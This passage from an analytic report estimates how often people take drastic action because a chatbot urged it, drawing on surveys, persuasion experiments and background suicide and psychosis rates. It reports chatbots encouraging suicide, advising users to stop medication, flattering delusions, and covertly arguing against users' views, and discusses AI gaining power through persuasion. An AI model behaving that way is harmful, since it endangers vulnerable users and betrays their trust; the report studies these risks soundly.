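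In the same survey, 15% said their chatbot at times made them feel less in touch with reality. That is about 4% of adult internet users, or 400 times Alexander's loose estimate, so most of them probably meant something much milder than psychosis. More reassuringly, 35% said the chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and people who notice flattery can discount it.

The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people’s relationships* (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which 13% of American adults had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had not told any human. Friends and relatives who don't know about these conversations can't object to the advice given in them. The article also reports a *Science* study that found sycophantic AI makes people less willing to take responsibility.

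### People who say a chatbot saved them

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected the answers in late 2021, around the time Chail joined the app. At the time, Replika gave crisis contacts to users who typed words associated with suicide, and psychologists had written some of its replies.

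The 3% probably doesn't apply to all Replika users. Nine in ten of these students were lonely, and people who disliked the app would mostly have left before the month was up. More importantly, the survey included only living users, so it could find suicides that Replika had prevented but would miss any that it had encouraged.

The students were also judging what they would have done without the chatbot, and they may have been wrong. Even if only three of the 30 were right, the chatbot would have saved one life for every 335 students surveyed. Chatbots could therefore prevent more suicides than they encourage, although a death at a chatbot's urging would still count as a case.

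### A trial of everyday advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people follow a chatbot's advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population. Most chose a problem with their health, career or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to the chatbot about hobbies instead.

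Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about hobbies.

The control group shows that people follow advice about personal problems more often than advice about hobbies, but not how many would have done the same things without any advice. Someone who asks how to get fitter may already intend to exercise, and a chatbot that suggests exercise will then get credit for it. How strongly people intended to follow the advice, as stated right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they later said they had. The 75.6% is therefore not the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed.

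Whether people followed the advice is also self-reported, and they may have exaggerated to please the researchers. A conversation usually contained several suggestions, so someone told to change careers and to start by updating their CV might have updated only the CV and truthfully said yes.

That possibility matters for the trial's most worrying result, that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. A language model rated the most prominent advice in each conversation by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. When the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice, but they may have meant advice other than the piece the model rated. Very few people received advice with the highest stakes, and Luettgau and colleagues left seven of them off their chart because the groups were too small. The trial is good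 evidence that people follow more than trivial suggestions, but weak evidence about whether they follow irreversible ones.

The researchers also had a second model check every reply and replace any that seemed harmful before the participant saw it. Without this filter, 22 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Participants could therefore have followed such a reply only if the filter missed it.

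People were slightly more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had their personal details (77.7% versus 73.6%). Sycophancy overall made no clear difference, although flattery did in a later exploratory analysis. High compliance doesn't show that the advice helped, because people who had discussed a problem felt a little worse immediately afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, and there was no difference two to three weeks later.

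A single 20-minute conversation may also understate the influence of a chatbot that someone uses every day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had their personal information. The same paper cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons were bad.

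### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In the British trial, the chatbot advised people who wanted help. In other experiments, researchers instruct a chatbot to change what people think or do. The advantage of these experiments over the British trial is that a control group shows what people would have done anyway.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using 14,779 British adults. After talking with a persuasive chatbot for about seven minutes, people could go to an outside website and sign with their name and email address. The chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

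The chatbots that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The chatbot had led them to act on a view they already held. Something similar may happen in grade 3 cases, where the user already has the idea.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the chatbot gave 21p more than a control group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1, and the earlier conversations with either the chatbot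 or the fundraisers had no detectable effect on what they gave.

Both studies used short conversations on a subject the researchers chose, which might never come up in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general assistant and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After a month of normal use, one group's assistant began to argue against its users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group kept the normal assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

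Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by 1 percentage point, a change small enough to be due to chance. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it, but this explains only part of the gap. Among people who did receive the covert argument, a brief remark in a discussion of something else still had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation on a broader measure of opinion.

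Timing also exaggerates the gap, because the effects of persuasion fade. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after persuasive conversations about policy, about 14% of the chatbot's original effect remained.

These limits protect most users, who discuss many things with a chatbot and then do something else. They protect a person in a delusional spiral much less, because that person may talk about one idea for hours every day.

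### From modest acts to drastic ones

The experiments measured acts that cost people little:

| Act | Did people want advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Following everyday advice | Yes | 76% said they had |
| Signing a petition | No | 13 to 20 percentage points more than the control group |
| Giving away part of a £1 bonus | No | 21p more than the control group |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | No | About 2 more clicks than the control group |
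| Stopping essential medication or attempting suicide | | No experiment |

The petition study included the clicking task, whose effect was no longer statistically significant without one of the eight petitions. The chatbot therefore had much less influence on whether people did a dull task that took some effort than on whether they signed a petition. This is one comparison, and clicks and signatures are measured in different units, but it suggests that people comply less as an act becomes more demanding.

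The 76% can't apply to suicide. In October 2025, 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT had encouraged only 1% of them to go through with it, and three-quarters of those had done so, about 9,000 people would have died in a single week, which nobody could have overlooked. Either chatbots encourage suicide much more rarely than that, or people resist the encouragement far more often than they resist advice about exercise, and probably both.

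People have good reasons to treat ordinary advice differently from advice to do something drastic. They usually ask for ordinary advice about something they want to achieve, and they can stop following it if it doesn't work. A drastic act frightens people and takes preparation, which gives friends or doctors time to intervene. Eugene Torres changed his medication on ChatGPT's advice but did not risk his life on it.

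However, a person in a delusional spiral may not see the act as drastic. Torres stopped his tablets to escape a world he thought was false. To someone who believes that, the chatbot's instruction may look like modest, useful advice. The responses of average healthy volunteers are therefore a poor guide to how a vulnerable user will respond, and compliance could be very low in the population but high in a small group.

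### What researchers could test instead

A direct experiment would have a chatbot urge some vulnerable people, chosen at random, to do something dangerous. No ethics committee could approve it, because the risk to participants would far exceed what the study could justify. Telling participants beforehand that the advice might be dangerous would also distort the result, since they would be less likely to follow it, and telling them only afterwards couldn't undo a death.

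Even the safer studies have to remove the chatbot behaviour most relevant to this report. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful replies and thought it would be ethically very difficult to deliberately vary the stakes. In a pilot for their five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions to prevent this.

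Researchers could instead test safe acts that demand more of people. They might ask people to give away £1, £10 or £100 of their own earnings, and refund the money afterwards. Or a chatbot could urge people to give up social media for a month, while a control group received only neutral information. The petition study is a good model because it counted completed signatures rather than asking people what they had done. If compliance fell steeply between £1 and £100, that would be evidence that very few people would comply with drastic requests, but it would not measure how many.

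A second approach would test helpful urging in people who are already at risk. A chatbot could encourage some suicidal users more firmly than others to call a crisis line, as long as everyone received proper help. It could also remind some patients to take their medication, and pharmacy records would show whether they collected it. These tests would measure how often vulnerable people do what a chatbot urges, without the chatbot urging anything harmful. The results might not apply to dangerous acts, since someone might follow helpful advice but resist harmful advice, or the reverse.

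A study of how often vulnerable people take drastic action at a chatbot's urging would have to be large. If one in 1,000 complied, researchers would need about 3,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and many more to tell whether people would have acted the same way without the chatbot.

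## Comparison with ordinary rates of suicide, psychosis and violence

Some chatbot users would kill themselves, become psychotic or kill someone even if chatbots had no effect. The expected number of each event is its rate in the general population (the background rate) multiplied by the number of users. With hundreds of millions of users, even rare events add up to large numbers.

### How many events to expect

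In 2021, 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide, an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reports a pooled rate of 26.6 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. The homicide rate in 2024 was 5.1 victims per 100,000 people, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*.

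The table applies these rates to ChatGPT's users in October 2025, to its current users, and to the roughly 1.8 billion user-years since its launch.

| Event | Per year, 800 million users | Per year, 1.2 billion users | Since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 72,000 | 108,000 | 160,000 |
| First psychotic episodes | 210,000 | 320,000 | 480,000 |
| Homicide victims | 41,000 | 61,000 | 92,000 |

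Sam Altman has publicly made a similar estimate, starting from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assuming that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, which gives 1,500 suicides among users a week, or 78,000 a year (Fortune, 2025).

ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population, so these totals need adjusting. For suicide, the largest adjustment is probably for children. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and few of them die by suicide or use ChatGPT. Excluding them raises the rate to about 12 per 100,000 and the total for 800 million users from 72,000 to about 98,000. American users also raise the total, because the US rate is 14.4 per 100,000, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *US 2024 Suicide Final Data* (2026). If a fifth of users were American, this adjustment alone would raise the total from 72,000 to about 81,000.

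Having many young adults among chatbot users lowers the expected number of suicides, at least in the United States, where people aged 80 and over have the highest rate, according to the CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*. The mix of continents matters less. Annual rates in Our World in Data's *Suicide rate, 2000 to 2021* (2024) range from 6.6 per 100,000 people in South America to 11.1 in Europe, so 800 million people from any one continent would have between about 53,000 and 89,000 suicides a year.

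Youth has the opposite effect on psychosis. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that psychosis often begins in adolescence or early adulthood, the ages at which people use generative AI most. The total of 210,000 is therefore probably too low, given users' ages. Adjusting for country is harder, because 79% of the studies that Jongsma and colleagues found were European.

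The expected number of homicides depends most on which countries the users live in. SDG Action's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives regional homicide rates of 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 11.7 in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. The expected total is therefore higher for a group of users in Brazil than for a group of the same size in Japan. These rates are based on victims, and the number of killers will differ somewhat.

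Users may also be unhappier than other people of the same age and country. A 2026 study by Roy Perlis and colleagues, as described by Harvard Kennedy School, linked daily AI use with depressive symptoms. If depressed people use chatbots more, we should expect a higher suicide rate among heavy users even if the chatbots do them no harm.

### Why the logs would mention it

People in distress look for someone to talk to, and many now talk to a chatbot. In a survey that Tech Policy Press cites, 22.2% of people aged 18 to 21 asked generative AI for mental health advice.

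If one in ten of the 72,000 users who die by suicide each year had written to ChatGPT about suicide, there would be 7,200 such logs a year, or about 140 a week. A relative who read one would find it hard to believe that the conversation had nothing to do with the death.

Most people who write such messages don't die soon afterwards. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users came to 1.2 million people a week in October 2025. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number at 1.35 million, based on 900 million users. The 72,000 suicides a year come to about 1,400 a week. Even if everyone who died had described a plan to ChatGPT that week, more than 99.8% of the 1.2 million would have survived the week.

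Even psychiatrists find it hard to predict who will die by suicide. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* retells the story of a woman who decided to end her life so suddenly that she could truthfully have said at her last appointment that she wasn't considering it. Someone interrupted her attempt. The article uses such stories to argue against the simple claim that a chatbot caused a death.

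### The known cases against these totals

Seven of the eleven main cases in this report ended in the user's suicide. The Human Line Project's longer list has 17 deaths, not all of them necessarily suicides. At ordinary rates, 160,000 suicides would be expected among ChatGPT users since launch, or about 9,500 for each of those 17 deaths. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* adds few cases, since only four of its 185 accounts mention a death by suicide and five describe harm to others. Only a handful of killings by users in a delusion are known, including Soelberg's and the one in Maine, compared with an expected 92,000 homicides.

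Survivors of suicide attempts are even rarer in the public record than deaths. In the United States, 2.9 million people reported a suicide attempt in 2024, about 59 for every death. At that ratio, 72,000 deaths a year among users would correspond to more than 4 million people attempting suicide, only a few of whom have ever been in the news because of a chatbot.

The known cases may be coincidences. They are far fewer than the deaths we should expect among users even if chatbots had no effect, so their number is not evidence that chatbots cause deaths.

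But the same comparison shows that few of these cases become public. If thousands of users a year die after mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, and the public learns of a few dozen at most, nearly all such logs stay private, including any in which the chatbot did harm. If ChatGPT had raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would have caused about 1,600 deaths since launch, and 17 known deaths would be about 1% of them. In *Psychiatric Facilities Are Being Bombarded by AI Users*, Wilkins reports a marked increase in patients whose crises centre on AI. The article relies on accounts rather than admission statistics, so it doesn't show whether these patients would have come to hospital anyway.

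A count of deaths fits both readings. To choose between them we have to look at what the chatbots wrote.

### What coincidence cannot explain

Background rates can explain why a user died and why the chat log mentions suicide, but not why the chatbot approved. Zane Shamblin may have been one of the thousands of users who would have died that year in any case, but that would not explain why ChatGPT told him he was ready. Raine's parents call ChatGPT their son's "suicide coach", according to PolitiFact, and background rates can't rebut that allegation because it concerns what the program did.

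The same applies to psychosis. Pierre and colleagues report that hours before "Ms. A" entered hospital, GPT-4o told her that "The door didn't lock" and that it was waiting for her to knock again. Although lack of sleep and a stimulant might explain her illness, they don't explain why GPT-4o wrote this.

A log that shows encouragement does not prove that the encouragement contributed to the death. If ChatGPT had encouraged suicide in 1% of those 7,200 logs, 72 people a year would die after being encouraged, even if the encouragement affected none of them. A series of logs like Shamblin's would therefore establish that chatbots sometimes urge suicide, which is the second factor in the rate, but not whether the urging affected what people did, which is the third.

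Coincidence is hardest to rule out for suicides, which make up most of the known deaths. It is a much worse explanation for the journeys of Gavalas and Wongbandue, because there is no background rate for trips made on errands invented by a chatbot.

### Could national statistics reveal an effect?

Only a large effect of chatbots on suicide would be noticeable in national totals. The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, so a 1% rise would be about 490 deaths. Chance alone could make two successive years differ by about 600, even if the underlying risk stayed the same. The underlying risk also changes. CNN reported that the suicide rate rose 10% in the two years to 2022, and Newsday reported that 2024 had roughly 500 fewer suicides than 2023.

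| Year | US suicides | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49,476 | Opened in November |
| 2023 | About 49,300 | 100 million (November) |
| 2024 | 48,824 | More than 200 million (August) |
| 2025 | 48,789 (provisional) | 800 million (October) |

The 2025 figure comes from *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) and may rise slightly as late records arrive. Suicides stayed almost level while ChatGPT's use grew about fourfold. If chatbots had added 5%, or about 2,400 deaths, something else would have had to prevent nearly as many in the same year, which is possible but unlikely. A 1% rise, or about 490 deaths, could easily go unnoticed in these numbers, although it would be many times the number of known cases worldwide. If a third of Americans used chatbots every week, a 1% national rise would mean a 3% rise among users.

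In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Omary and Huddleston (2026) argue that if chatbots were a meaningful cause of adolescent suicide, the suicide rate should have risen with chatbot use, but it levelled off after 2018. However, ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022, and few people confided in it before 2024, so most of that period can't test the claim. The argument is good evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a small one.

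Other factors were also reducing suicides. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* suggests the 988 crisis line, wider health benefits and distance from the pandemic as possible causes. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* describes a *JAMA* study in which Vishal Patel and colleagues projected how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide from July 2022 to the end of 2024 without 988. Actual deaths were 11% lower than projected, a difference of more than 4,300. Deaths were 18% lower in the states where calls rose most and 11% lower where calls rose least.

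*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) studies the same policy by comparing states whose crisis lines had more or less room to improve. It finds no detectable fall in suicides and rules out even a modest one in the short run. The two studies reach different conclusions even though the policy had a known starting date and left clear differences between states. Chatbots are harder to study because they spread gradually and everywhere. In Patel's data, a 1% rise in suicides due to chatbots would have been about 390 deaths, and it would only have made the hotline look slightly less effective.

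Data on hospital visits are more recent but have a similar problem. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues found in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that visits for suspected attempts fell from 16.6 to 15.5 per 10,000 emergency visits between 2021 and 2025. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the rate fell by 21% over the whole period but rose from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000 between 2024 and 2025, when chatbot use also rose sharply.

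Most of that rise of nearly 8% came from a fall in teenagers' visits for all other reasons. The number of suspected attempts in this age group rose by only 2%. The largest increases since 2021 were among people over 55, who are unlikely to be the heaviest users of chatbots, and the increase at ages 55 to 64 had mostly happened by 2022. The study did not examine chatbots, and its results offer no clear evidence that they played a part.

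Psychosis statistics are even less suited to this comparison. No published analysis appears to have tested whether chatbots changed the number of psychosis admissions. In Ontario, new diagnoses among people aged 14 to 20 rose by about 60% between 1997 and 2023, almost entirely a period before ChatGPT, according to ReachMD's *Rising Rates of Psychosis in Younger Generations* (2026). *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mental health and addictions-related visits* cites earlier research that found a 66% rise in adolescent psychosis admissions there during the pandemic. Counting errors can also be large. NHS England (2026) found that it had overcounted the caseload of its early-psychosis services by about 23% in March 2025.

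Astral Codex Ten's strict estimate is one new case of chatbot-related psychosis per 100,000 people a year, which would add about 4% to the ordinary rate of first episodes. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 people a year. An increase of this size could occur without showing up in any of these series.

### Lives saved and lives lost

National statistics reflect the net effect of chatbots, which is the harm they cause minus the harm they prevent. A count of consequential compliance is a gross figure, because it includes everyone who acted at a chatbot's urging. If ChatGPT's encouragement led to 300 suicides a year and its support prevented 1,000, the country would record 700 fewer suicides a year than it would have without ChatGPT, but the gross count would still include the 300.

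Chatbots could plausibly prevent some suicides. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites the number of people willing to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts as a reason for hope, since chatbots could reach far more of them than conventional services do. If ChatGPT prevented just 1% of the 72,000 suicides expected among its users each year, it would save 720 lives a year, far more than the number of known deaths. Nobody could identify the people saved, and they would have no reason to sue.

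Omary and Huddleston suggest there are "dozens of unobserved positive outcomes" for every case of AI psychosis or suicide, but they have no measurement to support that number. They cite 30 Replika users who credited the app with stopping a suicide attempt, and a survey in which more than 90% of young people who had used a chatbot for mental health support found it helpful. But Anthropic found that people also give high ratings to conversations with Claude that mislead them, so satisfaction is weak evidence of lives saved.

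The net effect could also be worse than the gross count. Someone who confides in a chatbot may not call a friend or a crisis line, and could die without the chatbot ever encouraging it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites research in which chatbots underestimated suicide risk. In a survey of Americans under 50 by the mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, far more people named generative AI than the 988 line as a possible source of support. A chatbot that replaces better help does harm that a search for cases of urging would miss, though it probably does good when the person would otherwise have told no one.

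### A study that could settle it

The best study would link chat logs to medical and death records. *Teen Suicide and the Outcomes of Surviving Peers* (Cuddy, Currie and colleagues, 2026) offers a model, though on another subject. It used linked records from South Carolina to compare students who had lost a schoolmate to suicide with similar students who had not, before and after the death. The loss raised the chance of a self-harm diagnosis by nearly 50%. Deaths from assault and traffic accidents had no comparable effect, which makes it more likely that the cause was the suicide itself rather than grief in general.

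For chatbots, the study might run as follows:

1. The company finds users who described a suicidal plan, and classifies the chatbot's replies as encouraging, neutral or discouraging.
2. Researchers match each encouraged user with others of the same age, sex, country, medical history and pace of messaging, whose messages were just as serious.
3. An independent agency links both groups to hospital and death records, so that the company never sees the records and the researchers never see names.
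4. The researchers compare suicides and attempts over the following weeks, and check deaths that a chatbot should not affect, such as those from cancer. A difference there would mean that the groups were not really alike.

A weakness of matching is that chatbots tend to go along with whatever the user wants, so they may give the most encouragement to the people most determined to die. Those people would die more often even if the replies had no effect.

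Changes of model could help researchers separate a chatbot's effects from differences between the people who use it. Users did not choose when OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025 or when it withdrew the update days later. People who became suicidal that week should therefore have been much like those who became suicidal a few weeks earlier or later, except that they talked to a more agreeable chatbot. If more of them died, the update would be the most likely reason. A few days may be too short to reveal harm that builds up over months, so researchers would also want to study the longer periods before and after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default.

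The study would need a large but manageable number of people. If 1 in 1,000 suicidal users normally died during the follow-up, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and about 1.6 million in each to detect a 10% rise. OpenAI's own estimate implies more than a million suicidal users every week, though only some live in places with records that researchers could link. If the study also included similar people who don't use chatbots, it would measure the net effect of chatbot use. Researchers could study psychosis the same way, but killings are probably too rare.

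## A combined estimate, and what it says about deliberate persuasion

Until researchers link chat logs to medical records, any estimate of how often people take drastic action at a chatbot's urging has to start from known cases and allow for unknown ones. The total could be from about 20 to 40,000, depending on what counts as a case and how many are unknown.

### From twenty cases to forty thousand

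The smallest count includes only people for whom there is specific evidence that a chatbot urged an act and that they did it. Eight of the eleven main cases qualify, and Chail makes nine. Four more people, including a patient whose chatbot "Noah" encouraged him to skip doses, come from the newer lawsuits and the psychiatric case reports.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how safely language models respond to deluded and distressed users, summarises several other cases from the press. In one, a chatbot persona told a teenager with schizophrenia, who was in an acute crisis, to kill herself. She attempted suicide and survived. In another, a mother reported that a chatbot had advised her son to stop taking his medication, but the summary doesn't mention whether he stopped.

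That makes about 15 cases, and rounding up to 20 allows for a few that an English-language search would miss. Twenty is generous, because several of these cases rest on a complaint or a one-line summary rather than a chat log. New lists also repeat some known cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its simulations on real people, including Chail, the Belgian man and someone who, like Soelberg, thought his mother was plotting against him.

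The second count includes every case on the Human Line Project's list, the longest available. According to Audience Intelligence, a website that summarises a BBC investigation, the exact number is 414. The third count multiplies 400 by an *under-reporting factor* of between 10 and 100, which is the number of actual cases for each known one.

| Count | Cases | With a billion users | Per user-year |
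|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of both urging and act | 20 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 90 million |
| All tallied cases | 400 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Tallied cases × 10 | 4,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 450,000 |
| Tallied cases × 100 | 40,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 45,000 |

The last column is the better one. It uses the 1.8 billion user-years of ChatGPT, although some of the cases involved other chatbots. Including them might raise the total to 3 billion user-years, which would lower every rate by 40%.

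None of the four rows is a good estimate by itself. The first assumes that every case has become public, and the other three include people who had a crisis but did nothing drastic at a chatbot's urging. Only a few dozen of the 400 may be cases of consequential compliance. If the number is 40, multiplying by 10 to 100 gives 400 to 4,000 cases since ChatGPT's launch. The geometric mean of that range is about 1,300 cases, or one for every 1.4 million user-years.

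A reasonable estimate is one person in a million per year, though the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. At ChatGPT's present size, one in a million would be about 1,200 people a year. The estimate is an average over four years, and much of the evidence comes from the months when GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI's newer models encourage harm far less often in tests, so ChatGPT's current rate may be well below the average.

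### Which assumption matters most

Chance has a small effect on the estimate. If cases occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which can be used to calculate the averages compatible with a given count. For 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval is 12 to 31, or one case per 148 million to one per 58 million user-years. For only the four clearest cases (Gavalas, Wongbandue, Torres and Wan), it is 1.1 to 10.2, or about one per 1.7 billion to one per 176 million. The real intervals should be somewhat wider, because cases that involve the same model in the same months are not independent.

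| Assumption | Range | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation around 20 cases | 12 to 31 | 2.5-fold |
| User-years | 1.8 to 3 billion | 1.7-fold |
| Share of tallied cases that are consequential compliance | 10% to 100% | 10-fold |
| Under-reporting factor | 1 to 100 | 100-fold |

The under-reporting factor matters most, and nobody has measured it. One clue is the shortage of known cases outside the United States. If the risk is the same everywhere, there should be about 45 main cases worldwide, roughly four times the 11 known. Astral Codex Ten's survey gives some support to this assumption, since readers inside and outside the United States reported AI psychosis among their acquaintances at similar rates, although 77 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference. If only one American case in ten also becomes public, the overall factor is about 40.

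The Danish patient notes may have mentioned chatbot use for only about one in 43 of the patients who used chatbots, although they probably mentioned it for a larger share of those whose use was harmful.

For acts that do no damage, such as going outside with a hammer and meeting nobody, the factor could be well above 100. For deaths, a factor of 100 is hard to believe. If there had been 40,000 cases, all fatal and spread over time in proportion to use, about 13,000 would have happened in 2025. A fifth of those, or 2,600, would have been in the United States, more than 5% of the country's suicides that year. American suicides stayed level in 2025, so the highest count is plausible only if most of the acts were not fatal.

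### Why other measurements give higher rates

The company, hospital and survey figures are all higher than one in a million because they measure things that are more common than drastic action at a chatbot's urging.

| Measurement | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs |
| OpenAI | 1 in 1,400 users a week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
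| Astral Codex Ten, loose | 1 in 10,000 people a year | Odd or psychotic behaviour that acquaintances noticed |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | 1 in 100,000 people a year | New psychosis with no known risk factor |
| Danish patient notes | 1 in 100,000 inhabitants a year | Symptoms that a chatbot may have worsened |
| Combined estimate | 1 in 1 million users a year | A drastic act, partly because a chatbot urged it |

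The similarity between the two company figures is mostly a coincidence, because OpenAI counted people over a week and Anthropic counted conversations. If each Claude user had four conversations a week, and the severe ones were spread evenly, about one user in 325 would have a severe conversation each week. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) calls the two figures comparable, but also warns that the definitions are broad, that the detection methods differ, and that delusions are fairly common among people in general.

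OpenAI's figure is also compatible with the combined estimate. Even if the same people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, there are 700 of them for each person estimated to take drastic action in a year. Chatbots may never have urged most of them to act.

The loose survey figure is a closer comparison, because it is a yearly rate per person. If it and the combined estimate were both right, there would be one drastic act for every 100 people whose friends noticed something was wrong. This is believable, since many of those people had only developed odd ideas. But the two groups don't fully overlap. A survey about AI psychosis would probably have missed Bowen Wan, who stopped her epilepsy medication but had no reported delusions.

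The term used for the problem can change the count. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because psychosis also involves hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning. A count of psychosis should therefore be lower than a count of delusions in the same population, and neither measures how many people took drastic action.

### The case that talk has little power

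A rate of one in a million seems to suggest that an AI can't do much to people by talking to them. The writer Andy Masley made a related argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (2025), before most of these measurements existed. He used published rates of religious delusions in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to estimate that one person in 444 is especially prone to them, which would include about 2.25 million of a billion weekly chatbot users. He then assumed that 10,000 users believed a chatbot was God, which is 1 in 100,000 of all users and only 1 in 225 of those already prone.

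Masley concluded that we should expect such delusions when a product has a billion users. He wrote that nobody would be surprised to learn that thousands of YouTube viewers thought God was speaking to them through the site's recommendations.

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at UCSF, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers don't cause the mania. Sarma says heavy chatbot use could be the same kind of symptom, though he considers this only one possibility. This fits Masley's view, but the comparison applies better to falling ill than to taking drastic action, because a chatbot can advise people to stop taking their medication.

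Masley was writing about delusions, but his argument extends to whether an AI could gain power through conversation. Chatbots have had hundreds of billions of conversations, many of them with lonely or unwell people, and very few of those people seem to have done anything drastic as a result. Those who did mostly hurt themselves or, like Gavalas at the airport, achieved nothing, so an AI that needed people to carry out a plan would get little use from them.

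Scott Alexander's explanation in the Astral Codex Ten post may also explain why the rate is low. He thinks most people stay in touch with reality less by reasoning than by noticing what the people around them believe. He compares a chatbot spiral to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person adopts the delusion of someone they live with. Separating the two usually cures the person who adopted the delusion. If he is right, most users are safe because they have other people to talk to, and even a more eloquent chatbot would have to compete with those people's influence.

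*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the view that language models might add little to persuasion of any kind, and suggests two possible reasons. Models may be no more persuasive than the best human messages, or their effects may cancel out when both sides of an argument use them. The first reason looks weaker now that a chatbot has raised more money than professional fundraisers in an experiment. The second applies to election campaigns but not to someone who spends all night talking to one chatbot.

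Some of Masley's own evidence also looks weaker now. He suggested that spiritual delusions spread in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's user base doubled around then, but the figures OpenAI gave that summer imply growth of 40% between the end of March and August. He also thought that people could get ChatGPT to support crazy claims only by working hard to find exactly the right prompts, but Allan Brooks got its support even when he asked it for a reality check.

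Masley's main point holds despite these errors, since a product with a billion users will have many deluded users whatever it does. It is harder to conclude from this that chatbots have little power to make people act, because the low rate depends on how often chatbots urged people to act.

### The case that the rate is no ceiling

The estimate comes from undirected conversations, in which chatbots usually urged drastic acts as a by-product of agreeing with their users, even though companies trained them not to urge such acts. The chatbots also didn't choose their users. A system built to persuade could urge people far more often and choose whom to urge, so the undirected rate can't be an upper limit on what it could achieve.

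Some people doubt that the chatbots were this aimless. The online discussion *Take precautionary measures against superhuman AI persuasion* includes the claim that there is weak evidence of ChatGPT seeming to try to induce psychosis under some conditions. A participant replies that ChatGPT does sometimes act in ways that induce psychosis, but probably because it matches the user's mood, not because it intends to. Chail's messages support the reply, because his chatbot took no consistent position on the attack.

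The safeguards were also imperfect. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that ChatGPT will readily agree that it shouldn't drive people toward psychosis and can describe how to avoid doing so, but may still do it in a real conversation with a vulnerable user. Yudkowsky and Soares see this gap between knowing what is good and acting on it as a warning about more capable systems. If they are right, a company can't show that a model is safe by asking it what it should do.

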